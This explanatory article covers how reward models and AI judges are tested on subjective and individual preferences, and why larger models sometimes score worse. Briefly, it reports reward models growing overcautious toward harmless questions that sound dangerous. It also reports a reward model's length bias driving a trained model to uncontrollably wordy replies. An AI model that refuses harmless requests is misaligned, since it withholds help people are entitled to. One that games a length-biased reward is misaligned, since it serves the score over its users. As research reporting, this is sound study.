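# When larger reward models and AI judges do worse on subjective and individual preferences

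## Reward models, AI judges and the kinds of preference they predict

A reward model predicts which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers build one by training a language model on comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train another language model or to select from that model's answers. An AI judge takes less preparation because it is a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the better answer. Both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and their errors carry over into the systems that developers train or rank with them.

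Larger models usually make better reward models, but there are exceptions where the preference is a matter of taste. InternLM released reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion (B) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They scored 80.6, 86.6 and 89.5 respectively on RewardBench, a widely used general test. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on what individual users wanted. On questions about society and culture, the 20B model picked the right answer in 67% of pairs, compared with 75% for the 7B model. Whether that makes the 20B model the worse judge depends first on what each test counts as the preferred answer.

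### Learning from comparisons

Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Each comparison becomes a training example with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the score r. Training then adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.

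The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a preference for answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts a 73% preference for A, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

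For each pair, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training changes the two scores more when the model gave the choice a lower probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how, over many labels, this moves the predicted probabilities towards the win rates in the data. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, which the formula converts to a 60% probability of choosing A.

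The gap between two answers' scores can in principle reflect how much people disagree about them, but few pairs get a hundred labels. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts preference datasets, which have roughly as many answers as comparisons, with chess ratings, which are based on few players and many games. The reward model therefore has to infer a 60/40 split from similar pairs. Information about how strongly people prefer an answer also tends to be lost, because developers commonly reduce ratings on a five-point scale to "chosen" and "rejected". Even a perfectly accurate 60% is ambiguous, because it could mean that six people in ten always prefer A or that everyone picks A six times in ten.

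### Judges that score and judges that write

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number as its score. It takes little compute to run, so it suits jobs that involve scoring many answers, such as best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The drawback of a scalar reward model, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, is that the score doesn't explain why one answer beat the other.

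A generative reward model also learns from comparisons, but it gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained one set of judges to output only the letter A or B and another to reason first, then used both to supply preferences for training story-writing models. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with the letter-only judges reached a higher peak rating. A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can therefore be less useful for training. The experiment can't establish that reasoning was the cause, because the two sets of judges also differed in training method, and the ratings came from a 32B reference model instead of human readers.

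An AI judge's prompt sets the criteria it uses to compare answers. The textbook reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat test MT-Bench. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. It also tells the model to "be as objective as possible" and has no place for information about who is asking. Researchers use judges of this sort to rank chatbots, and many also use them to produce the comparisons that reward models are trained on.

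Some papers group prompted judges with trained reward models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts prompted judges as the most common generative reward models, and Ma and colleagues list GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same group as models trained specifically to judge. The distinction is still useful because developers who train a reward model know which comparisons went into it and can change them, while a prompted commercial model's preferences come from general training on data that outsiders seldom see.

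### Whose preference?

Papers use "subjective" for at least three different targets. In an invented example, someone asks how to take up running. Answer A is an eight-week plan with a table of distances. Answer B is four sentences that suggest going out tomorrow for twenty minutes and walking when necessary. Of 100 people, 60 prefer A. Ines, who has abandoned several such plans, prefers B.

The pooled preference is A, a single label for the whole group. The spread of preferences is 60 to 40, and Ines's individual preference is B. A judge can be right about one of these and wrong about another, even though all three concern the same pair of answers.

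| Judge | Score gap, A minus B | Predicted preference for A | Pooled preference (A) | Spread (60% for A) | Ines (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.0 | 88% | right | wrong | wrong |
| Calibrated | 0.4 | 60% | right | right | wrong |
| Contrarian | −0.5 | 38% | wrong | wrong | right |

Most studies report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score; guessing gives 50%. If the label is the majority's choice, the confident judge and the calibrated judge have the same accuracy on this pair. But the calibrated judge's training penalty, averaged over the 100 people, is 0.67, while the confident judge's is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 for giving each answer a 50% chance. A larger model that merely became surer of the majority's choice would therefore look unchanged in a study that reports accuracy and worse in one that reports the penalty.

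A judge with no information about the individual annotators can match at most 60 of these 100 choices. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the maximum accuracy on several older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%, because annotators disagreed. For RewardBench, they therefore looked for pairs where one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. So the test that the 20B InternLM model won largely excludes differences of taste by design.

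Other tests include subjective preferences, though not always of the same kind. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models improved on objective tests but not clearly on subjective ones. Its subjective labels came from visitors' votes on a chatbot comparison site, from trained annotators working towards consensus, and from GPT-4. All of these are pooled preferences in the sense used here. Even the site votes are pooled, because the test treats them as if one person had cast them all, although they come from different people.

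Ma and colleagues tested individual preferences. In one of their pairs of answers, a doctoral student who is bored with the work asks whether to tell the supervisor. Both answers are sensible. The correct one recommends an open conversation with the supervisor, which is on this user's rubric, the written list of criteria for judging the answer. The other advises the student to reshape the research alone. By default, the models in this test didn't receive the user profile, meaning the past questions from which a judge might work out what the person wants. Without it, a judge can be right about a particular user only by luck or because that user wants what most people want. The gap between 75% and 67% is real, but it isn't evidence that the 20B model is worse at using information about a person, since neither model had any.

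### What size normally does

Good evidence supports the expectation that larger models do better. The prediction error of language models falls predictably as they grow, and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found the same pattern in its own POLAR reward models, whose error on held-out data falls as a power law in the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which surveys reward models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, concludes that larger ones generally handle new material better. Raychev and colleagues saw clear gains between 0.6B and 14B even in creative writing, although among their reasoning judges the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one. They used a 32B model from the same family as the reference standard, so some of the gain may come from models becoming more like that 32B model as they grow.

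The likely reason is that a larger language model starts with more knowledge and can detect finer differences between texts. This helps when general knowledge is enough to judge which answer is better, but knowing more about running doesn't reveal what Ines has given up on before.

When performance doesn't rise steadily with model size as expected, scaling is called flat if performance shows no clear change, inverse if it falls throughout the range, and non-monotonic if it rises over some sizes and falls over others. Real curves don't always fit just one label. Lambert and colleagues used two families of chat models as reward models, calculating scores from the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Tülu 2 scored 71.7 at 7B, 73.4 at 13B and 76.1 at 70B. Qwen1.5 scored 68.7 at 7B, 69.8 at 14B and 68.2 at 72B. The Qwen1.5 results meet the definition of non-monotonic scaling, but they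 differ by less than two points, so "flat" is just as fair a description.

The choice of model sizes can also affect whether a study finds inverse scaling. On society and culture, the InternLM models scored 56%, 75% and 67%, from smallest to largest, so a test of only the two larger ones would have shown inverse scaling. "Scaling" also sometimes refers to the amount of training data instead of the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues varied both, and the two curves need not have the same shape.

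### What else changes with size

A larger model is often also newer, more capable and trained on different data. These properties are separate from size, and the differences they make can be bigger than the drops in question. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the original test, includes three reward models from the company Skywork that are all the same size, 8B, but have scores up to 11 points apart. Two were built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, and the earlier scored 73.1 and the later 84.1. The third, from the later series but built on a Qwen3 base, scored 78.4.

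A reward model's performance can depend heavily on its training data. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes plain Bradley–Terry models with 0.6B to 8B parameters, trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. They led seven benchmarks and beat recent generative reward models. If one of them also beat an older 70B model, a developer could not conclude that small judges are better, because the result would reflect data selection rather than size.

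Commercial models raise a different difficulty, because their makers rarely publish parameter counts. Comparing one year's flagship model with the next shows how results vary with capability and release date. That may well be what a buyer cares about, but it can't isolate the effect of size.

The cleanest public evidence comes from families like InternLM's, where one developer trained several sizes of model on the same 2.4 million preference pairs. Even these comparisons do not isolate the number of parameters from other differences between models, a problem Raychev and colleagues warn of in their own Qwen3 models. The InternLM results support this warning. On *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors, the 20B model leads the 7B model overall, by 68.3 to 67.1, but trails it in mathematics, by 66.8 to 71.4. Since mathematical answers are right or wrong, the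 20B model's weaknesses are not limited to subjective preferences.

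## How to test whether a larger judge is worse

Suppose a developer has two reward models from the same family, with 7B and 20B parameters. The 7B model is right on 70% of a set of preference pairs, and the 20B model on 67%. The larger model may really be worse, but the three-point gap could also come from the particular pairs in the set, an unlucky training run, wrong labels, or some difference between the models other than size. Most of the work of ruling out these other explanations comes before running the models.

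### The target and the models

The developer first decides whether the judge should predict the pooled preference, the spread of preferences or one person's preference, and then collects labels of that kind. The models should differ in size and in as little else as possible. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Among models of similar size, the best beat the popular Llama 3 models by 3 to 14% on RewardBench. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version already trained on example answers scored 84.2. Comparing a raw 7B model with a chat-trained 20B model would therefore mostly measure the difference in training.

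"The same training recipe" can mean identical settings or equal effort in finding good settings for each model. *RewardBench 2* reports trials with one to three passes through the data and a twentyfold range of learning rates (the size of each training step). The 70B models were then trained with only the best combination. This saves computing, but settings that suit a smaller model may handicap a larger one. Ahrabian and colleagues searched ten learning rates separately for each model, which is a fairer way to compare what each size can do.

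Establishing the shape of the curve of performance against model size requires at least three sizes. To show that performance peaks in the middle, a test must detect both the rise to the peak and the fall after it. If it has an 80% chance of detecting each difference, its chance of detecting both is between 60% and 80%.

### Accuracy, selection or loss

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure, but it may not reflect how the judge will be used. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, also reports best-of-N accuracy, which counts a success only if the judge ranks the preferred answer above every alternative. A judge that is right in 90% of pairwise comparisons would rank the preferred answer above three alternatives only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore more relevant to a developer who uses the judge for best-of-N sampling.

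If the target is the spread of preferences, the natural measure is the average training penalty, or loss. When 60% of people prefer A and the judge predicts a probability p for A, the loss is

−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

A judge that picks the preferred response 60% of the time has an average log loss of 0.673 if it assigns each pick a probability of 60%, and 0.984 if it assigns 90%. Loss can therefore rise with model size because larger judges are more overconfident, even if they rank responses just as well.

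To check whether overconfidence explains the larger model's higher loss, the developer can divide all of each model's score gaps by a single constant, chosen for that model to minimize its loss on separate pairs. This changes no rankings. In the example, dividing by about 5.4 turns a 90% prediction into a 60% one. If the larger model's loss then drops to the smaller model's level, overconfidence explains the difference. If it stays higher, the larger model is ranking more pairs wrongly or is worse at telling close contests from lopsided ones. An AI judge that outputs only a letter has no score gap, so the developer needs the probability it gave to that letter, or the share of repeated verdicts that chose it.

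### How many pairs the test needs

Any set of pairs is a sample, and another sample would give slightly different accuracies. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies for this reason. If each model judges its own separate sample of n pairs, the standard error of the difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap. To plan a test, the developer chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, d, and turns the calculation round:

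n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size d (80% power). V is the variance of the difference on a single pair. If both models are about 70% accurate, each contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to V, so V is 0.42. Detecting a three-point gap then takes about 3,700 pairs per model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer pairs than testing them on separate sets. Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, and they cancel out when the developer subtracts one model's result from the other's on each pair. That leaves the pairs that exactly one model gets right. If those make up 20% of the set, V is 0.20 − 0.03², or about 0.199, and the test needs about 1,700 shared pairs.

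Only one of the models would be right on 340 of those 1,700 pairs. A three-point gap means the 7B model is right on about 196 of the 340 and the 20B model on about 144, a difference of 52. If the models were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 18, the square root of 340. The difference of 52 is 2.8 times that.

| Gap to detect | Separate samples, pairs per model | Shared pairs, if the models differ on 20% |
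|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,000 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 620 |
| 8 points | 520 | 240 |

The 20% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that V on shared questions is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. Those questions all had correct answers, so a developer working with matters of taste should count the disagreements in a pilot. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that sharing questions cut the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, the tests were too small to resolve any gap of two points or less at 80% power.

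Miller's own example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. He assumes that each model is scored by the probability it gave to the right answer, and these scores vary less than simple right-or-wrong marks. Kotawala also warns about standard sample-size calculators. In one example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, a common shortcut for models tested on the same questions gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028.

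These formulas treat every pair as independent, but preference data often include many pairs from the same user or prompt. This multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of pairs per user and c is the correlation between the differences on one user's pairs. With ten pairs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the requirement rises from 1,700 pairs to about 3,300. The increase can be far larger. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621 because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

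Judges that write out their reasoning add another source of noise because they may give different verdicts on the same pair. Wang found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several verdicts can help a great deal. On a coding test with 164 questions, giving both models the same questions and averaging their answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against reducing the model's randomness instead, because that can change its accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) collected eight verdicts for each order of the answers and used the majority, which also guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first.

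To claim that scaling is flat, the developer should decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. With 1,700 shared pairs, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the observed gap, so even if the observed gap is zero, the true gap could be a two-point drop.

### Many comparisons and repeated training runs

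Comparing three sizes with one another on four topics takes twelve tests. If size made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level would be 46%. A drop on one topic is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the developer noticed it before testing it.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For twelve tests, it raises the requirement from 1,700 shared pairs to about 3,000. For Kotawala's 40 tests, it multiplies the requirement by 2.11. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power, and the library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every pairwise comparison, including any that a researcher might have left out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that begins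 with a single test of whether any of the models differ.

More pairs can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data and settings can still differ because of the random seed, which fixes the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences smaller than that. For 90% power, their formula for the number of runs per version is

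runs = 2 × (3.24 × σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs of each version.

Reward models' scores may vary less between runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, varying only the seeds, and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on two sets of human preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the same formula gives two runs per size to detect a three-point gap. When the gap is smaller, comparing single runs can still rank the sizes wrongly. On one of the sets, the 3B models averaged 69.2% and the 770-million-parameter models 68.5%. If the results follow a normal distribution, comparing one run of each would put the smaller model ahead about one time in six.

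Reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can also behave very differently in use. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models with different pretraining seeds to pick the best of 16 answers, the models disagreed more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports widely varying scores from ten identically trained reward models. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers.

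If each size is trained only once, a good run at the smaller size and a bad run at the larger one can look like an effect of size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when models were trained on addition, the runs at many sizes split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. One run of each size is enough to compare two finished models, but not to conclude that 20B models are generally worse than 7B models. That requires several runs at each size, which few developers can afford for a 70B model.

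### Wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose each pair has a correct label, and the recorded label matches it with probability q. A judge with true accuracy a agrees with the recorded label when both are right, which has probability aq, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). The observed accuracy is therefore

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a

The gap between two judges' observed accuracies is their true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the share of labels that are right. If three labels in four are right, the factor is 0.5, so judges with true accuracies of 80% and 85% score 65% and 67.5%. If each judge is tested on a separate sample, detecting the gap takes about 5,600 pairs per judge instead of about 900. Noisy labels can therefore make a useful gain from size look like no gain.

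*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula, which allows successes and failures to be mislabeled at different rates. It estimates those rates from a small set of trusted human labels and uses them to correct results from a much larger set of cheap labels. A developer can do something similar by having careful annotators relabel a few hundred randomly chosen pairs.

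The derivation assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the label errors. If they are, and q is above 0.5, noise can shrink a gap but can't reverse it, whereas shared errors can. Suppose the labels favour long answers and the 80% judge does too, and so agrees with 40% of the wrong labels instead of 20%. Its observed accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, well above the better judge's 67.5%. Shared errors are a particular danger when an AI wrote the labels, because a judge from the same family may have the same biases.

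### Disagreement and the ceiling

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to see whether annotators disagree because of mistakes and unclear instructions or because their judgements differ. They cite a study of television violence in which researchers sought high agreement and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The strict rules had produced consistent labels that few viewers would accept. For preferences, it also helps to show some people the same pair twice. Contradictory answers from the same person are noise, but stable differences between people are part of what a subjective test should measure.

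Those differences also limit accuracy. A judge that knows nothing about the individual must give everyone the same answer on a given pair, so its accuracy on that pair can't exceed the share of people who prefer the more popular option. Its ceiling on the whole test is the average of those shares. On four pairs that split 90/10, 70/30, 60/40 and 50/50, the ceiling is 67.5%. If a small judge already scores 66%, a larger one can gain at most 1.5 points unless it also receives user profiles.

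The ceiling is hard to estimate from a few annotators. On a pair that truly splits 60/40, three annotators will show an average majority share of 76%, because small groups are often unanimous by chance. Predicting each annotator from the other two, with ties broken at random, gives 52%, which is too low. The true 60% lies between the two estimates, and adding annotators brings them closer together.

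Human annotators have limits too, so a judge's score is more informative when compared with a human's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and the omitted annotator each agree with the rest. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and the same people must label every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that last requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, the AI passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

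Two judges may both pass the test, so passing doesn't show which is better. Omar and colleagues suggest ranking judges by the agreement of their mixed human and AI panels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between AI answers, agreement rose from 0.14 with Gemma 3 4B to 0.25 with Gemma 3 12B, but fell from 0.20 with Llama 3B to 0.12 with Llama 8B. The two Llama models come from different releases, so the drop may not be due to size.

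Their test is also least informative where people agree least. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets on preferences between AI outputs had agreement below 0.2. Pooling annotators can also hide failures for particular groups. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

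### Checklist

1. Decide whose preference the judge should predict, and collect labels of that kind.
2. Compare at least three sizes from one family, with the same data and equal effort in tuning.
3. Pick the measure that fits the judge's job. If it is loss, correct for overconfidence before comparing.
4. Set the smallest gap that matters and calculate the number of pairs before starting.
5. Run every model on the same pairs, and allow for several pairs from one user or prompt.
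6. Count every comparison, including those that showed nothing, and correct for the total.
7. Train each size more than once, or limit the claim to the models tested.
8. Estimate the label error rate and the ceiling before blaming size for a flat or falling curve.

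## Model size and pooled human preferences

The main evidence that size stops helping on matters of taste is the WorldPM study by Wang and colleagues. The result is surprising because the study's subjective tests all use pooled preferences, and a larger model should know more about what people in general like. AI judges from the same model family do agree with the public more often as they get larger.

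### The WorldPM experiment

The researchers, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, built reward models from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters. Their preference data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. An answer accepted by the person who asked the question got one extra vote. This gave about 15 million pairs, and they trained each model on every pair once.

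All model sizes used the same batch size and learning rate. The shared learning rate probably didn't hurt the 72B model much, because the 7B model's results hardly changed across the three rates the researchers tried. They tested each model repeatedly during training on 12 sets of answer pairs from other sources, using loss as their main measure.

| Test sets | Preferred answer | Loss with more training data |
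|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | The one without a planted flaw | Falls at every size |
| Objective (6) | The one that is demonstrably correct | 1.5B: no improvement; 7B: falls on some, rises on others; 72B: falls on all |
| Subjective (3) | The one that voters, annotators or GPT-4 chose | Levels off or rises at every size |

The planted flaws include factual errors and polished replies that miss the question. Even the smallest model got better at spotting them with more data. On the objective sets, which cover coding, mathematics, science questions and following instructions, the 7B model improved at basic programming but got worse on harder coding problems and graduate-level science. Loss therefore rose on objective tasks that the model was too small for, as well as on matters of taste.

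The three sources of subjective labels differ in how strictly the choices were controlled. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site that shows two chatbots' answers side by side, voted for whichever they liked. HelpSteer2's annotators followed written guidelines, and its makers checked that the annotators agreed with one another. GPT-4 made most of the choices for the RMB benchmark, also following guidelines, with some human checking.

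On these sets, the 1.5B model's loss differed clearly from that of the other two, but the 7B and 72B models had nearly the same loss despite a tenfold difference in size. The disappointing result therefore concerns the increase from 7B to 72B.

The pattern is sharper in a safety test in the study's appendix, which used RMB's pairs about harmlessness. Loss fell with training for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues link this to the models growing more cautious about questions that only sound dangerous, such as ones about weapons in a video game.

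### Separating style from substance

Wang and colleagues suspected that many subjective labels favor long, heavily formatted answers, and that their larger models had partly stopped favoring them. Results on held-out StackExchange pairs support the suspicion about the models. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had more votes, but only 57% when the shorter one did. Further training raised accuracy when the shorter answer had more votes and left it about the same when the longer one did. The models' choices also became less correlated with length with more data and with more parameters.

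To test the idea on the subjective sets, the researchers used style control. For each pair they took the model's score gap D and four differences in style: length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Each difference is the first answer's count minus the second's, divided by their sum. A regression then combines them:

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

The logistic function turns R into a predicted preference, and the regression fits α and β to minimize the loss on the labels.

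In an invented example, answer A has 300 tokens (roughly, words) and answer B has 100, so the length difference is 200/400, or 0.5. The model scores B 0.4 higher than A, so it gives A a 40% chance of being chosen. If voters chose A, the penalty is 0.91. If the regression finds that these voters like length, with α = 1 and β₁ = 1.2, R becomes −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, the predicted chance of A rises to 55%, and the penalty drops to 0.60. The labels still reflect the voters' taste for length, but the regression adds that taste to the model's predictions, so a model is no longer penalized for leaving it out.

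With style control, the 72B model beat the 7B model except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Style control changed the results a lot for the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, but very little for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had stricter rules. On the first two sets, the effect was larger for bigger models and longer training, as expected if the explanation is right.

But more training data still didn't reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but they suspect that StackExchange voters and the subjective labels differ in ways the four features miss, such as emotional tone or culture. They also note that longer StackExchange answers tend to reflect more effort, so some of what the regression counts as style may be substance.

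### How much of the result survives

The study's main curves use each model's raw scores, whereas style control also fits α, which rescales the scores to match the labels. Rescaling alone can lower the loss of an overconfident model, so a fair test of style compares the style-controlled curve with one that refits α but leaves style out. Wang and colleagues plot both, and the gap between them does grow with model size. On HelpSteer2, however, style hardly matters, so it can't explain why the 72B model is ahead, and the refitted scale is a likelier reason.

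A model's loss is also high when it confidently prefers the right answer but the label is wrong. One Arena visitor asked the chatbots to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The visitor voted for a false proof over an answer that gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the counterexample 2.6 points higher than the false proof, for a loss of 2.67. A model that scored it only 0.5 points higher would have had a loss of 0.97.

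The benefit of size is clearer in accuracy. Wang and colleagues then trained 7B and 72B models on ordinary preference data. Without style control, the 72B model ranked more Arena pairs correctly than the 7B model in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. These gains are small for a model with about ten times the parameters.

The study's headline obscures the fact that accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs rose with both model size and data. Those labels are the votes of many users, so they are pooled human preferences as much as the Arena votes are. The larger models did get better at predicting what a crowd likes, but transfer from the preferences of StackExchange voters to those of chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 did not improve. That is a narrower claim than "subjective preferences don't scale", and a developer could respond to it by collecting labels from the people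 whose preferences the model is meant to predict.

### Shorter answers and the judge's instructions

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling. A 7B chat model wrote 256 answers to each prompt, a WorldPM model picked one, and an AI judge graded the pick on two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. The WorldPM models picked shorter answers as their training went on, and the 72B WorldPM model picked shorter answers than the 7B WorldPM model.

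Arena Hard's judge is instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. The 72B model clearly won on this benchmark, with or without style control, and results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to choose the output that is best from a human perspective. Unadjusted AlpacaEval scores followed length so closely that the two model sizes looked alike, and the 72B model led only after scores were adjusted for length. The 72B model did best on AlpacaEval after training on only 0.6 million pairs, 4% of the data.

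For the same reward models, whether larger size appeared to help thus depended on a line in the judge's instructions. Neither benchmark settles what people want. AlpacaEval may underrate a reward model that favours short answers, but Arena Hard may overrate it.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for empathetic conversation, casts doubt on WorldPM's neutrality. The study used WorldPM's scores as the reward, and because longer answers scored higher, the language model's replies soon became uncontrollably wordy. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that WorldPM relied on length less as it grew, since it still always relied on length more than the StackExchange voters did. The remaining bias probably matters little when picking among 256 ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning can keep producing longer ones. A larger reward model can therefore be less biased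 and still be unsafe to train against.

### Larger AI judges agree more with the crowd

*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) is the most direct counterpoint to WorldPM and uses the same Qwen2.5 family and votes from the same website, Chatbot Arena. It gave models of six sizes the same prompt and compared their verdicts with visitors' votes on 6,500 pairs of answers.

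| Qwen2.5 judge | Agreement with visitors' votes | Correlation with Arena's ranking of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5B | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3B | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7B | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32B | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72B | 50% | 0.88 |

The votes include ties, so these percentages aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. A judge that picked one of the three outcomes at random would agree with the votes a third of the time, and the smallest judges do about that well. Agreement rose by five points from 7B to 72B, a range over which WorldPM's loss barely changed. The standard error of each figure is 0.6 points, so even the two-point increase from 32B to 72B is probably real.

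For the second column, each judge ranked 26 chatbots on prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and the researchers compared its ranking with the one from human votes. A judge can disagree with half of the votes and still rank the chatbots almost as people do, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of prompts. The 32B and 72B judges are indistinguishable on this measure. A developer who only needs a leaderboard therefore gains little from the larger judge, though it is somewhat better at reaching the right verdict on individual pairs.

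Salinas and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores content and always picks the longer answer. No judge smaller than 7B beat it on either measure. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that Arena voters like long answers. The rule is also a useful baseline, because a small judge that scores 42% instead of 36% still does no better than picking the longer answer. The larger judges beat the rule, so they must be responding to something besides length, although the study doesn't separate the two.

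Better instructions may not improve a weak judge. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for emotional-support conversations so that judges could count things instead of estimating them. The change reduced the spread among strong judges' scores by 85% but barely affected a Qwen2.5-7B judge.

Two differences probably explain why size helped in one Qwen2.5 experiment and not in the other. Salinas and colleagues counted matching verdicts, so overconfidence couldn't lower a larger judge's score. Their judges also hadn't first been trained on 15 million examples of what StackExchange users vote for.

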